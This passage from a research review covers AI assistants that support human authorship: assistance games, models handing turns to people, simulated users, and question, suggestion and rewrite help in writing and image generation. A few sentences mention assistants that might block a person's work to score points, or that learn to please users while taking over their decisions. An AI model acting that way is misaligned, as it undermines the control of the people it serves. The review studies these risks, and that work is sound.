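where *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *aₜ*ᴴ and *aₜ*ᴿ are the two players' actions, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Only the person can see θ. Since the reward depends on what she wants and not on whether she approves, the assistant gains nothing by misleading her. It does gain by asking, or by watching what she does.

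After each of her actions, the assistant updates its belief about every possible goal:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(her action | θ)

Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that the biologist is writing for specialists or for a general panel. She then replaces a technical term with a plain one, which she would do 80% of the time for a general panel and 20% of the time for specialists. The assistant's probability that she is writing for a general panel rises from 50% to 80%, and it can write the next paragraph in plainer language without asking her. To do this, the assistant needs a good model of the biologist. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises that the update depends on how she would act across different situations, not just on the action the assistant observed. If she replaces technical terms for every reader, the edit is no evidence of who the reader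 is.

Earlier work had solved only versions of the game with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The person sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to help build the house without seeing the blueprint. Placing or removing a block correctly earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

A standard reinforcement learning method failed here. Nearly everything the assistant tried early in training was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that it might then learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs at each location, and another predicts what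 the person will do next. The assistant plans its moves by searching through possible futures, as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

With a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person placed or removed from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only 3%. Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitator, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert, and they needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked that it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

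Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models with assistance games too, with messages as the actions. CollabLLM already comes close, since its simulated user has a goal that the assistant must uncover. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues based their clarifying assistant on an assistance game, but it reasons about the user's possible goals during the conversation and needs no extra training. The share of users' preferences it satisfied was about 6 percentage points higher than for an assistant that always asked clarifying questions.

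The Minecraft players, however, had a blueprint showing what the house should look like. The biologist may not know what her proposal argues until she writes it, so an assistant that settles on a goal early could decide the argument for her. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) addresses this by training models to explore in small steps and help users discover what they want before producing anything complete.

### Whether models involve a person at the right time

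A capable model may turn to a person less often simply because it needs less help. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models involve people when it is useful. A model and a person are in the same small maze, and the team succeeds as soon as either reaches the exit. Only one of them can move each turn, and the model decides which. It can move itself or give the person the turn, with or without a recommended direction. The researchers varied how far each player started from the exit, which changed how useful the person's position was without changing the person's skill.

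| Model | Mazes solved alone | First turn given to person: model closer | Equal distance | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three models that could solve the mazes alone gave the person the turn mostly when the person was closer. Command R usually couldn't solve them alone, and it showed no such pattern. Much of its behaviour probably reflects poor navigation, although it might seem the most collaborative of the four if judged only by how often it involved the person.

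Whenever a model gave the person the first turn, it also recommended a direction. The advice made sense because the model could see the whole maze and the person could see only the part around them. The person could ignore the advice, but they often made moves the model had chosen, so they were taking part without deciding. When the distances were equal, the strong models almost always made the move themselves. This was reasonable because the task rewarded speed and placed no value on the person's participation.

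The study covers 480 games, and the only human players were four of its authors. The prompt called the partner a "teammate" and did not identify the partner as human. The results describe how these models share a simple task with someone in a better or worse position. A person's advantage over a model is much harder to identify in writing a proposal than in a game where the map shows it.

### Simulated users and real ones

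Most of these methods need a simulated person for training, testing or both, and a language model playing a user may not behave like a real one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people but in up to 77.8% with simulated users, who volunteered details early and rarely lost patience. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

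Simulated users could teach an assistant to ask too few questions, by volunteering everything, or too many, by patiently answering every one and so understating the burden of being asked. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues partly guarded against this by giving their assistant a different model of the user from the one used to test it, but both were language models.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tests the problem most directly. It compares assistants that differed only in the simulated user they were trained with. One was trained with a language model told to role-play a user, as in CollabLLM, and its score with that simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared pairs of assistants on writing tasks, following CollabLLM's study protocol, they preferred this assistant to the untrained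 version only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred an assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on messages from real chatbot users to the untrained version 58.1% of the time.

This weakens the case for CollabLLM's training method but doesn't overturn its results, because Suh and colleagues used a smaller model and a different reward, and had people choose between replies side by side instead of rating one assistant. Their findings suggest that a simulator's realism matters more than its general ability. A larger role-playing model brought no significant benefit, whereas a larger simulator trained on real messages produced a better assistant. The difference between training with the two kinds of simulator was biggest in creative writing and not statistically significant in mathematics and programming, where success depends more on solving the problem than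 on accommodating the user.

In AssistanceZero, too, simulated builders worked best when they drew on human data. The best ones combined planning with imitation of real players, using recordings of just five people over 18 sessions. Builders that only pursued the goal as efficiently as possible predicted people's actions poorly and produced the least helpful assistants. But real data does not guarantee realism. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, four models specialised in simulating users or human-like behaviour were no more realistic than ordinary ones. The agent also succeeded less often with them than with people, which the researchers attribute to the simulators' trouble following complicated role-playing instructions. A simulator that works for open-ended conversation may therefore fail when playing a customer with a specific ticket to change.

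The studies with real users are somewhat encouraging. People preferred Empower, rated CollabLLM highly and did less work with AssistanceZero, and *DiscoverLLM* reports that its gains in simulation carried over to people. However, these studies mostly measured preference, ratings and effort, and people do not always prefer the assistant that leaves them in control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual in conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. This may be a weakness of short-term feedback, or people may really want to defer to the assistant. Either way, an assistant trained to please the biologist could learn to make more of her decisions than she would later endorse.

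## Questions, suggestions and rewrites in writing and idea generation

The form of an assistant's help also affects how much of the work a person decides. Suppose the biologist has written one rough line, "test whether the protein protects cells from heat". An assistant could ask her which cells she means and who would use the answer. It could list three ways to extend the aim and leave the writing to her. Or it could turn the line into a finished paragraph for her to approve. She supplies most of the content when the assistant asks questions and very little when it rewrites. Comparing these kinds of help is therefore the most direct test of whether the person should remain the author.

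### Early co-writing experiments

The first experiments mostly varied how much text the model supplied. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024), 131 people each wrote three short argumentative essays. They wrote one without AI. For another, they could press a key to see five possible next sentences from the language model GPT-3, and for the third, five possible next paragraphs. Two raters scored the essays for quality from 1 to 7. Compared with writing alone, scores fell by 0.29 points with sentence suggestions and rose by 0.18 with paragraph suggestions. Dhillon and colleagues suspect that single sentences interrupted people's thinking without giving them a structure to build on.

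Paragraphs helped people who didn't write regularly the most, by 0.53 points. Professional writers showed no significant change, but there were only about seven of them. People's sense of ownership fell by 3.7 points on a 20-point scale with sentences and by 5.7 with paragraphs, which were more useful. They were also less satisfied with their essays in both cases, even though the paragraphs had improved them.

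In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some short-story writers access to story ideas from a language model. Evaluators found these writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But the stories were more similar to one another. The researchers compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using the AI while writers as a group produce a narrower range of stories.

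In both experiments the model supplied content. They could not show whether a model that supplied less, and asked more, would avoid the losses.

### Five ways to develop one idea

Maier and colleagues ran an experiment in which 486 people looked for new uses for car features such as cameras, sensors and lights. They randomly assigned each person to one of five groups, four of which used GPT-4.1.

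In the rewrite group, participants described an idea in up to ten words. The model returned a more original, useful and detailed version of up to 40 words, and participants could edit it before submitting. In the suggestion group, the model offered three bolder variations on the participant's idea and later three ways to make it more practical. The participant wrote the final version.

In the question group, the model gave participants a little-known fact about a car feature, with a question about how it might change the idea. It then did the same with an analogy from another field. Participants chose the most promising version, and the model's next questions covered what problem it solved, who would use it and what was missing. One participant first proposed using car cameras for video calls. After learning from the model that such cameras can work in low light and infrared, the participant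 turned the idea into a system for detecting threats to personal safety.

A fourth group chatted with the model however they liked, and a fifth had no AI. Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated each idea's originality and usefulness from 1 to 7, and the average of these ratings was its quality score. The researchers calculated diversity from embeddings:

diversity of an idea = 1 − cos(its embedding, average embedding of the group's other ideas)

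The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so an idea that matches the average of the others scores 0.

| Help | Quality (1–7) | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Rewrite | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |

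Only rewrites (*d* = 0.55) and questions (*d* = 0.36) produced significantly better ideas than working without AI. Rewrites scored 0.15 points higher than questions, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the researchers didn't test this difference, and it could easily arise by chance in groups of about a hundred. No group did especially well, since a score of 3 meant "low" on the experts' scale. The experiment also didn't include ideas from the model alone, so it can't show whether the participants added anything to what the model would have produced by itself.

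The advantage of questions is clearer for ownership (*d* = 0.57 compared with rewrites) and diversity (*d* = 0.76). People who answered questions still felt 0.4 points less ownership than people who worked without AI, but this loss was roughly 60% smaller than the loss with rewrites.

High diversity isn't always a good sign. Ordinary chat produced ideas as varied as questions did, but Maier and colleagues think this was partly because some of the chat group's ideas strayed from the task. A separate analysis compared each person's first draft and final version with the group's first drafts. Diversity rose by 0.07 with questions and fell by 0.03 with suggestions and 0.09 with rewrites. However, the rewrite group's first drafts were unusually far apart, averaging about 0.50 compared with 0.37 in the question group. The rewrite group could use only ten words in their first drafts, so some of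 the later fall may reflect the change in length.

Rewrites reduced mental workload by 16 points compared with working alone, but questions did not reduce it. Differences in workload explained only 3% of the variation in ownership, so effort does not seem to produce ownership by itself. Suggestions were nearly as demanding as questions and did not significantly improve quality, ownership or diversity.

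### What people did with the help

To find out why, the researchers coded 20 conversations from each of the four AI groups. Participants in the rewrite group had the final say because they could edit the model's version, but 90% accepted it without elaborating on it. In the suggestion group, 25% added nothing and 55% added only small details, typically ones the model had already mentioned. In the question group, 60% made substantial additions and the other 40% developed a partly new idea. These percentages are imprecise with only 20 conversations per group, but the difference between the rewrite group, where 90% added nothing, and the question group, where everyone added something, is too large to put down to chance.

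Maier and colleagues propose that people fixate on a fully worked-out suggestion because it leaves them little to think about, whereas an open question requires them to come up with an answer. Participants' behavior fits this explanation, but the question group also received facts and analogies that the suggestion group did not, and these may have helped as much as the questions. Giving both groups the same facts would separate the two explanations. Deeper elaboration was associated with more diverse ideas but not better ones, so it can't fully explain why questions improved quality.

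The question "which result would change your mind?" might be more useful to the biologist than three ready-made aims if she has time to think about it. If she is filling in a routine data-storage statement an hour before the deadline, a rewrite is probably better.

### A second task

In the second experiment, Maier and colleagues asked 640 people to invent a product for British university students that would sell for under £40. First drafts were limited to 15 words, so they no longer differed in length between the groups. The researchers also added an iterative version of the model-led condition, in which the model wrote three complete alternatives, the participant picked one and could edit it, and the model then offered two further developments. Students, the intended customers, rated the results.

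Questions (*d* = 0.49) and single rewrites (*d* = 0.50) again improved quality by similar amounts compared with no AI, and iterative rewrites also improved it (*d* = 0.39). Suggestions and ordinary chat still made no significant difference. The task, raters and starting conditions had all changed, so this is good evidence that questions and rewrites both improve quality.

The findings on diversity replicated less well. Questions again led to more varied ideas than single rewrites (*d* = 0.39), but the difference between questions and iterative rewrites was small and not statistically significant (*d* = 0.14). Suggestions, which had narrowed ideas about cars, now led to much more varied ideas than single rewrites did (*d* = 1.04). The researchers think inventing a product made people look for real needs, so they used suggestions as inspiration instead of copying them. A model can write most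 of the text without making everyone's ideas alike, at least if people choose among several alternatives along the way.

Choosing did not preserve ownership. People who answered questions felt more ownership than those in either model-led condition, but the paper is inconsistent about which of those two was worse. The main analysis shows a much larger loss with the iterative version (*d* = 1.33, compared with 0.49 for single rewrites), while a second test gives the opposite order. The paper's discussion section also reports higher purchase intent for products from single rewrites, but students were on average less willing to buy those (2.24) than products invented without AI (2.34) or products from the question (2.51) and iterative (2.50) groups. The labels of the two model-led conditions may have been swapped somewhere, which would also cast doubt on the finding about diversity.

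Maier and colleagues recommend using questions while people explore ideas and sharing the work more evenly once they start refining a draft. This sequence is plausible, but neither experiment tested it. Both experiments used short, text-only tasks with members of the public, so they provide little evidence about experts, long projects, or images and music.

### Why AI makes ideas more alike

People who ask the same language model similar questions tend to get more similar ideas than if they had asked different friends, because the model draws its answers from the same probabilities and repeats the most likely ideas. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people using ChatGPT each produced more ideas than users of another creativity tool, but the group's ideas were more alike. The model had proposed similar ideas to different people, which none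 of them could have noticed from their own screen.

*Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer of 61 effect sizes from 19 studies, which found a small but statistically significant average loss of diversity. The loss was larger in tasks with narrow limits on what counts as an answer than in open-ended ones. A call for proposals on one disease is arguably such a task, so a funder might see a larger loss than the average.

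Using several different models may not make ideas much more varied. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to make models more creative. Some made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas from different companies' models still clustered together.

Another approach is to have people think independently before using AI. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) cites research in which groups solved problems better when their subgroups were only partly connected, because this kept them from settling on one solution too early. But writing a first idea independently is not enough, since everyone in the rewrite groups did so and the model's rewriting still made their ideas more similar. In *Too Late to Prune*, teams with early access to AI produced the most creative work on average, so a team that waits may gain diversity but lose some quality.

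Embeddings are also an imperfect measure of diversity. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* warns that they may miss differences human readers would notice. Two proposals about the same protein could have nearly identical embeddings even if one describes a much cleverer experiment.

### Directing is not authoring

In the question groups, the model generated questions and people answered them. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* tested nearly the reverse, with people deciding what to ask and the AI writing the answers.

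The study's 800 participants represented a charity that wanted to bring food into a refugee camp controlled by a local militia commander. They had 15 minutes to read 15 documents and prepare for a negotiation. One group had no AI, and a second had an ordinary chat assistant. A third had the assistant and a finished AI analysis of each side's positions and underlying concerns, their common ground and conflicts, and a possible deal. A fourth had the assistant and the same headings with nothing under them. As these participants questioned the assistant, the system filled in the relevant parts, and they could accept or reject later changes.

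Participants then answered written questions about the case, using their notes and the AI's output but not the original documents. Two experienced negotiators defined the relevant points, and coverage is the average share of those points that participants' answers included.

| Version | Coverage | Preparation effort (1–7) | Decision agency (1–7) | Ownership (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 26.5% | 6.39 | 5.04 | 5.91 |
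| Chat | 28.8% | 6.35 | 5.11 | 5.52 |
| Finished analysis | 29.8% | 6.55 | 5.12 | 5.23 |
| Analysis built at the person's direction | 33.0% | 6.17 | 5.11 | 5.10 |

People who directed the analysis covered 3.2 percentage points more than people who received a finished one, but the uncertainty ranges from slightly below zero to 6.5 points, so the two versions may be equally good. Directing also felt easier (*g* = −0.35), even though the finished analysis required no requests. The researchers hypothesize that this is because the finished analysis gave people a long text to read on top of the 15 documents, whereas people who built the analysis could take it in piece by piece.

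People who directed the analysis also used the AI for a wider range of tasks. They were more likely to ask it to interpret their own side, interpret the commander, compare the two and develop a strategy, whereas most requests in ordinary chat were for help with reading. Yet ownership was lowest in the directed version. It was only slightly lower than with the finished analysis, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance (*g* = −0.08). Directing the analysis therefore probably didn't reduce ownership further, but there is no sign that it restored any.

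The explanation is that choosing a question doesn't decide the answer. Someone who asks "why might the commander refuse independent workers?" chooses what the analysis will look into, but the AI chooses which reasons to give and how to phrase them. The person can reject the answer, but they are still judging content the AI produced. The researchers cite earlier work that identifies three sources of ownership: controlling something, knowing it intimately and investing oneself in it. Directing an analysis provides control, but it may provide little of the other two.

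The biologist would be in the same position if she asked an assistant what reviewers might object to, how her aims compare with recent work and which methods would suit those aims, and then pasted its answers into her proposal. She would have chosen the questions without deciding what the proposal claims. The researchers suggest that the AI could provide an adaptable structure and leave people to select, revise and write the content. That would be closer to how the question groups worked, but the researchers' experiment didn't test it.

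Directing did not make people much more critical either. Across all versions, only 2.4% of the 2,992 messages to the assistant asked it to check, defend, correct or support a claim. None of the AI versions helped people identify more of the risks in the deal they proposed, and the prepared structure had no heading for risks. Whoever designs the headings therefore makes some of the author's decisions.

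Two features of the experiment limit these conclusions. Only 45% of the people assigned to either structured version completed the study, compared with 55% for chat, and those who found the structure frustrating may have been more likely to leave. Nearly half of the participants also had no negotiating experience. A professional might bring more of their own reasoning to an AI analysis and so feel more ownership.

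### When directed work does feel like one's own

Some people feel strong ownership of work they only directed. Two respondents to the survey in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* had long wanted to create children's books or graphic novels but could not draw. They used AI to make the pictures and felt that the books were very much their own.

Unlike the negotiators, they had a story and a mental picture before they started, so they could tell whether an illustration was right. The negotiators had first seen their case only minutes earlier and had little to compare the AI's analysis with. If that is the reason, an experienced biologist could direct the AI through a section on her own method and still feel like the section's author, while a student who did the same might not.

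Other survey answers support this. Respondents disowned work they had merely approved, and one described being "in the loop" but not "in charge". They also disowned work they couldn't understand or evaluate. One person felt no responsibility for a program because so much of its code was a mystery, and expected to be annoyed if it ever needed fixing. This matters for oversight because someone who doesn't feel responsible for a program has less reason to look for its faults. But bad output sometimes made people feel more ownership, because rejecting it helped them work out what they wanted.

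The survey is only suggestive. It had 52 complete responses, mostly from highly educated people who use AI heavily, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks, social media and university mailing lists.

Respondents often mentioned voice as well. They disowned emails that sounded bland or artificial, and some felt more ownership after teaching a model their style. *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) tested this with 176 people. In varying order, each person wrote an email without AI, and a proposal and a cover letter with an assistant that suggested one sentence at a time on request. On a seven-point scale, ownership was about 1 point lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. The kind of text may explain some of this difference, because nobody wrote a proposal or a cover letter without AI.

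The comparison of styles is stronger, because the researchers randomly chose half of the participants to receive suggestions based on a sample of their own writing. This raised their feeling of ownership by about 0.43 points, but it also raised the share of AI text in their documents by about 5 percentage points. A tool can therefore make people feel more ownership without leaving more of the decisions to them.

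### What questionnaires can and cannot show

Researchers who evaluate creativity support tools rely heavily on such feelings. Of the 173 evaluations that Cox and colleagues reviewed, 50 used all or part of the Creativity Support Index, a questionnaire about how well a tool supports creative work. *AI Drawing Partner* (2025) describes the index's six dimensions, which cover how well the tool supports exploring, self-expression and working with others, how enjoyable and absorbing it is, and whether the results were worth the effort. An extended version for mixed-initiative tools adds communication, alignment, agency and partnership, but only two of the 173 evaluations used it. Cox and colleagues found no validated measure of ownership or agency in the studies they reviewed, so researchers generally write their own questions, which makes their results hard to compare.

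The index is useful for assessing whether a tool is pleasant and helps people explore, but it was not designed to measure control, and one of its dimensions may conflict with control. *Fabula* (2026), which describes an AI tool for fiction writers, includes a version of the questionnaire with an item on whether people became so absorbed that they forgot about the AI system. Although that is a good sign in a drawing program, in a tool that supplies half the plot it could mean that the writer has stopped noticing which ideas are the AI's.

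Other common measures are ambiguous too. Of the evaluations Cox and colleagues reviewed, 37 recorded how long people used the tool. Some researchers treated less time as a sign of efficiency, while others treated more time as a sign of engagement. People rated the quality of their own work in 34 evaluations, and outside judges rated it in 48. Only 10 evaluations measured the diversity of ideas, which researchers cannot detect with a questionnaire about a person's own experience.

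A person's feeling of ownership is also almost unrelated to the quality of the work. Among the 486 people in the car experiment, the correlation between ownership and the experts' ratings was 0.02. The feeling isn't a reliable guide to who did the thinking either. In the second experiment, one of the groups whose ideas the model had developed rated the AI's share of the creative thinking at only 40 out of 100, on average. They may have been right, since each person had supplied the original idea, but the rating alone isn't enough to tell.

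It is better to examine what people contributed. Maier and colleagues coded conversations by recording whether each new feature, mechanism, audience or constraint came from the person or the model. They then rated the person's contribution on a five-level scale, from accepting the model's text unchanged to giving the idea a different purpose. Two coders working separately agreed reasonably well (a weighted kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

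The same method could show that the biologist introduced the control experiment and the assistant introduced the sample size. But like an acceptance rate, it couldn't show whether she had thought about the sample size before accepting it.

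## Steering what a generative model produces

Suppose the biologist wants a picture for her proposal that shows a protein shielding a cell from heat. She types a description into an image generator, looks at the result, changes a few words and tries again. The generator acts only when prompted, so she holds all the initiative, and she knows what she wants. But her requests may not have the effect she intended, and after ten attempts the protein may still be on the wrong side of the cell.

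Steerability is how well a user can get a generative model to produce an output that meets her goal. It matters for authorship because if she settles for a picture after ten attempts, the model has determined every feature she gave up trying to change.

### What a model can produce and what a user can reach

A user may fail because the model can't make the picture, or because it can but she can't find a way to get it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these two causes by giving each picture a value to the user and splitting the shortfall:

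ideal − obtained = (ideal − best the model can make) + (best the model can make − obtained)

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose the ideal picture is worth 10 points to the biologist, the best one the model could make is worth 9, and she ends up with one worth 5. Better controls could gain her 4 points, while a model that could make a wider range of pictures but was no easier to steer could gain her at most 1.

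Many benchmarks measure only what a model can produce, partly because nobody else knows exactly what a user wants. Vafa and colleagues get around this by giving the user a goal:

1. The researchers give a model a caption, and it generates a picture.
2. A participant sees the picture and tries to reproduce it with the same model. The participant has five prompts and sees each result before writing the next.
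3. Other people rate how close the attempts came.

Since the model made the goal picture itself, the producibility gap is zero, and any remaining difference comes from steering.

The researchers tested ten image models with 277 participants and 554 goal pictures. Raters said they would be dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts and very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no progress. Poor prompts were only part of the problem, since for 54% of first attempts, judges thought the prompt described the goal picture better than it described the picture the model had made from it.

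Even the participants' progress was partly luck. The researchers had a language model rewrite each participant's first prompt without seeing the goal or any of the results. With as many attempts as the participants had, these rewrites achieved 52% of the participants' improvement from first to best picture, and with 20 rewrites they achieved 87%. Much of what looks like learning to steer may therefore come from having several tries.

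A designer can make a model more steerable by limiting what it can produce. A model that could produce only one picture would be perfectly steerable but almost useless. A milder restriction, limiting one model to a single random seed (the number that sets its starting noise), helped users get closer to their goals but reduced the variety of pictures the model could make.

All ten models are now outdated, and newer ones follow individual instructions well. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested image editors on 100 series of eight edits, with each edit starting from the previous result. Another AI model scored every result from 0 to 10.

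| Model | Follows instruction, edit 1 | Edit 8 | Keeps the rest of the picture, edit 1 | Edit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.75 | 8.83 | 9.79 | 7.51 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.65 | 7.99 | 9.58 | 6.80 |
| GPT Image 2 | 9.02 | 7.11 | 8.72 | 5.81 |

The models had more trouble keeping everything else unchanged than making the requested change. Some of the decline comes from the scoring, because any score below 6 sets both scores to 0 for the rest of the series. This rule is too harsh a measure for a user who can undo a bad edit. The test also had no human users, so it measures how well the models carry out instructions, not whether people can reach their goals with them.

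### Side effects in text

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of their test with five language models. Participants saw a news headline and a restyled version of it, and tried to get the model to turn the first into the second. Raters were very satisfied with fewer than a fifth of the results, and the last attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 47% of the time, so there was no sign of progress. The task was artificially hard, however, because participants could not use words that appeared only in the goal headline, whereas a real user who knew which words she wanted could type them.

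A more common difficulty is that a requested change brings others with it. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, scored texts from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They then asked models to change some of these attributes and leave the others as they were. They measured two kinds of error:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / size of the requested change

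side effects = unrequested change / total change

Suppose the biologist asks for a paragraph that is harder to read by 0.4 and no more formal. The model raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4. Miscalibration is the 0.1 shortfall in difficulty divided by the 0.4 requested, or 0.25. The total change is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the side effects are the 0.4 change in formality divided by 0.5, or 0.8.

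That example is close to what the researchers found. The best model had a median side-effect score of 0.72. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects were almost as large as those of smaller models. Results were worse when a request went against the usual pattern, such as asking for harder but less formal text, than when it followed the pattern. Better prompts did not solve the problem.

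Training a small model to reduce the total error worked better, cutting the error from 0.30 to 0.12 in a simpler test with two attributes. But side effects barely changed, going from 0.15 before training to 0.16 after. The original model had kept them low partly by returning 13% of the texts unchanged, which causes no side effects but doesn't fulfill the request. The size of the problem today is uncertain because the models tested are outdated (the newest were GPT-4.1 and Qwen3) and the researchers generated the goals automatically.

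### Choosing pictures instead of describing them

Many pictures are hard to describe, so Vafa and colleagues also tried steering mostly without words. After the user writes one prompt, the system slightly changes the numbers from which the model generates the picture and shows two variations. The user picks one or keeps the current picture, and the process repeats.

The size of the changes matters because tiny ones make little progress and large ones overshoot the goal. The researchers used reinforcement learning to set the size according to the round and whether the user had just accepted a variation. They trained the system on a simulated user who always chose the picture most similar to the goal. Such a user is much easier to simulate than an impatient customer, which may be why the training carried over to real people.

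In the test, 500 people steered Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small older model, towards either ordinary pictures or geometric tile patterns. A neural network trained on human judgements measured how similar the resulting images were to the goal.

| Way of steering | Gain in similarity: ordinary pictures | Tile patterns | Last picture better than first: ordinary pictures | Tile patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
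| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 0.029 | 55% | 56% |
| Choosing among random variations | 0.040 | 0.053 | 62% | 67% |
| Choosing among learned variations | 0.053 | 0.072 | 74% | 71% |

The learned method more than doubled the very small improvement from rewriting prompts. Slightly more than half of the extra gain came from choosing pictures, and the rest came from the training. On ordinary pictures, the difference between learned and random variations could easily be due to chance.

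People got closer to their goals when the system took more of the initiative. The system proposed what to try next, and people decided only which proposals to accept. This suits someone who can recognise the right picture but can't describe it, but it would frustrate someone who could say precisely what was wrong, because participants could not change the prompt after the first round.

### Five kinds of control

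Users can steer a generative model in several ways, including writing prompts and choosing pictures. These methods differ in how much the user has to specify and in whether the software enforces the request or leaves the model to interpret it.

| Control | What the user supplies | How it limits the output |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | A description | The model interprets it and fills in whatever it leaves out |
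| Sketch, pose or mask | A drawing, a stick figure or a marked area | The picture follows the lines or pose, or changes only inside the area |
| Slider | A value for one attribute | The output shifts along that attribute, and sometimes along others |
| Direct editing | A selected word, passage or shape, plus a short instruction | Only the selection changes |
| Branching | A choice of alternative, or an earlier version to return to | The next output starts from the chosen version |

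**Text prompts.** Users can learn to write better prompts, but they need to see how the model responds. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment in which 1,893 people each made at least ten attempts to copy a target picture. People using the image model DALL-E 3 came closer than people using its predecessor, DALL-E 2. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 and found that the better model accounted for 51% of the gain. The other 49% came from people adapting their prompts to it.

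A third group used DALL-E 3 with a language model that rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. The rewriting erased 58% of the gain. It usually added detail, which might help someone with a vague idea but hinders someone with a specific picture in mind. The targets were stock images rather than images the models had generated, so these results combine the producibility and steerability gaps.

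**Sketches, poses and masks.** A drawing can specify a layout that would take a paragraph to describe. ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala introduced in 2023, attaches a trained copy of part of an image model to the original. The copy takes a sketch or pose as input and adjusts the original's internal signals so that the picture follows it. In inpainting, the user marks an area and the model regenerates only that part. The biologist could draw the protein where she wants it, or mask the cell to regenerate it without changing the background.

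Vafa and colleagues mention both techniques but tested neither. Their test would need some changes to do so, because participants who could see the goal could trace it. Users may also misunderstand such tools. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) studied people using text, style-transfer and sketch tools, and found that participants' confidence did not match their understanding. Some thought of the generator as an advanced search engine.

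Music researchers were early to try sliders for steering generative models. In 2020, Louie and colleagues studied tools that let novices generate a piece part by part and adjust it with sliders. *AI Song Contest* (2020) summarises research from that time in which users found a music model's output unpredictable and hard to steer. Controls with a clear musical meaning increased the users' sense of agency and authorship.

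More recent systems can find the sliders automatically. For each prompt, the writing tool that Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, describe generates 30 drafts and looks for the main ways in which the model's internal activations differ among them. A second model names up to three of these differences. For a description of a thunderstorm, the sliders were "vividness", "sensory" and "dissonance". Moving them changes the activations while the model writes:

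new activation = old activation + size of old activation × (α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + α₃*v*₃)

Each *v* is the direction of one difference, and each α is a slider position from −1.5 to 1.5.

Sixteen people revised texts with the sliders and with ordinary prompts. They took 3.2 minutes per task with sliders and 5.7 with prompts, and rated their mental demand at 2 out of 7 with sliders and 5 with prompts. They judged their success about the same with both. Fifteen said they would not have thought of these changes if they had been writing a prompt. One participant said of the "dissonance" slider, "I couldn't think of how to describe it." But participants were lukewarm about whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, so sliders don't eliminate side effects.

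Sliders for images can be quite accurate. *ScoreDial* (2026) describes a dial for requesting a specific level of an attribute, such as how translucent a bar of soap looks. Fifteen people rated 40 soap pictures without knowing the requested levels, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those levels. The advantage over prompting is less clear when individual pictures are compared. In *HyperTransport* (2026), judges preferred pictures made with a strength dial in 95 comparisons and prompted ones in 40, but answered "both" or "none" in another 150.

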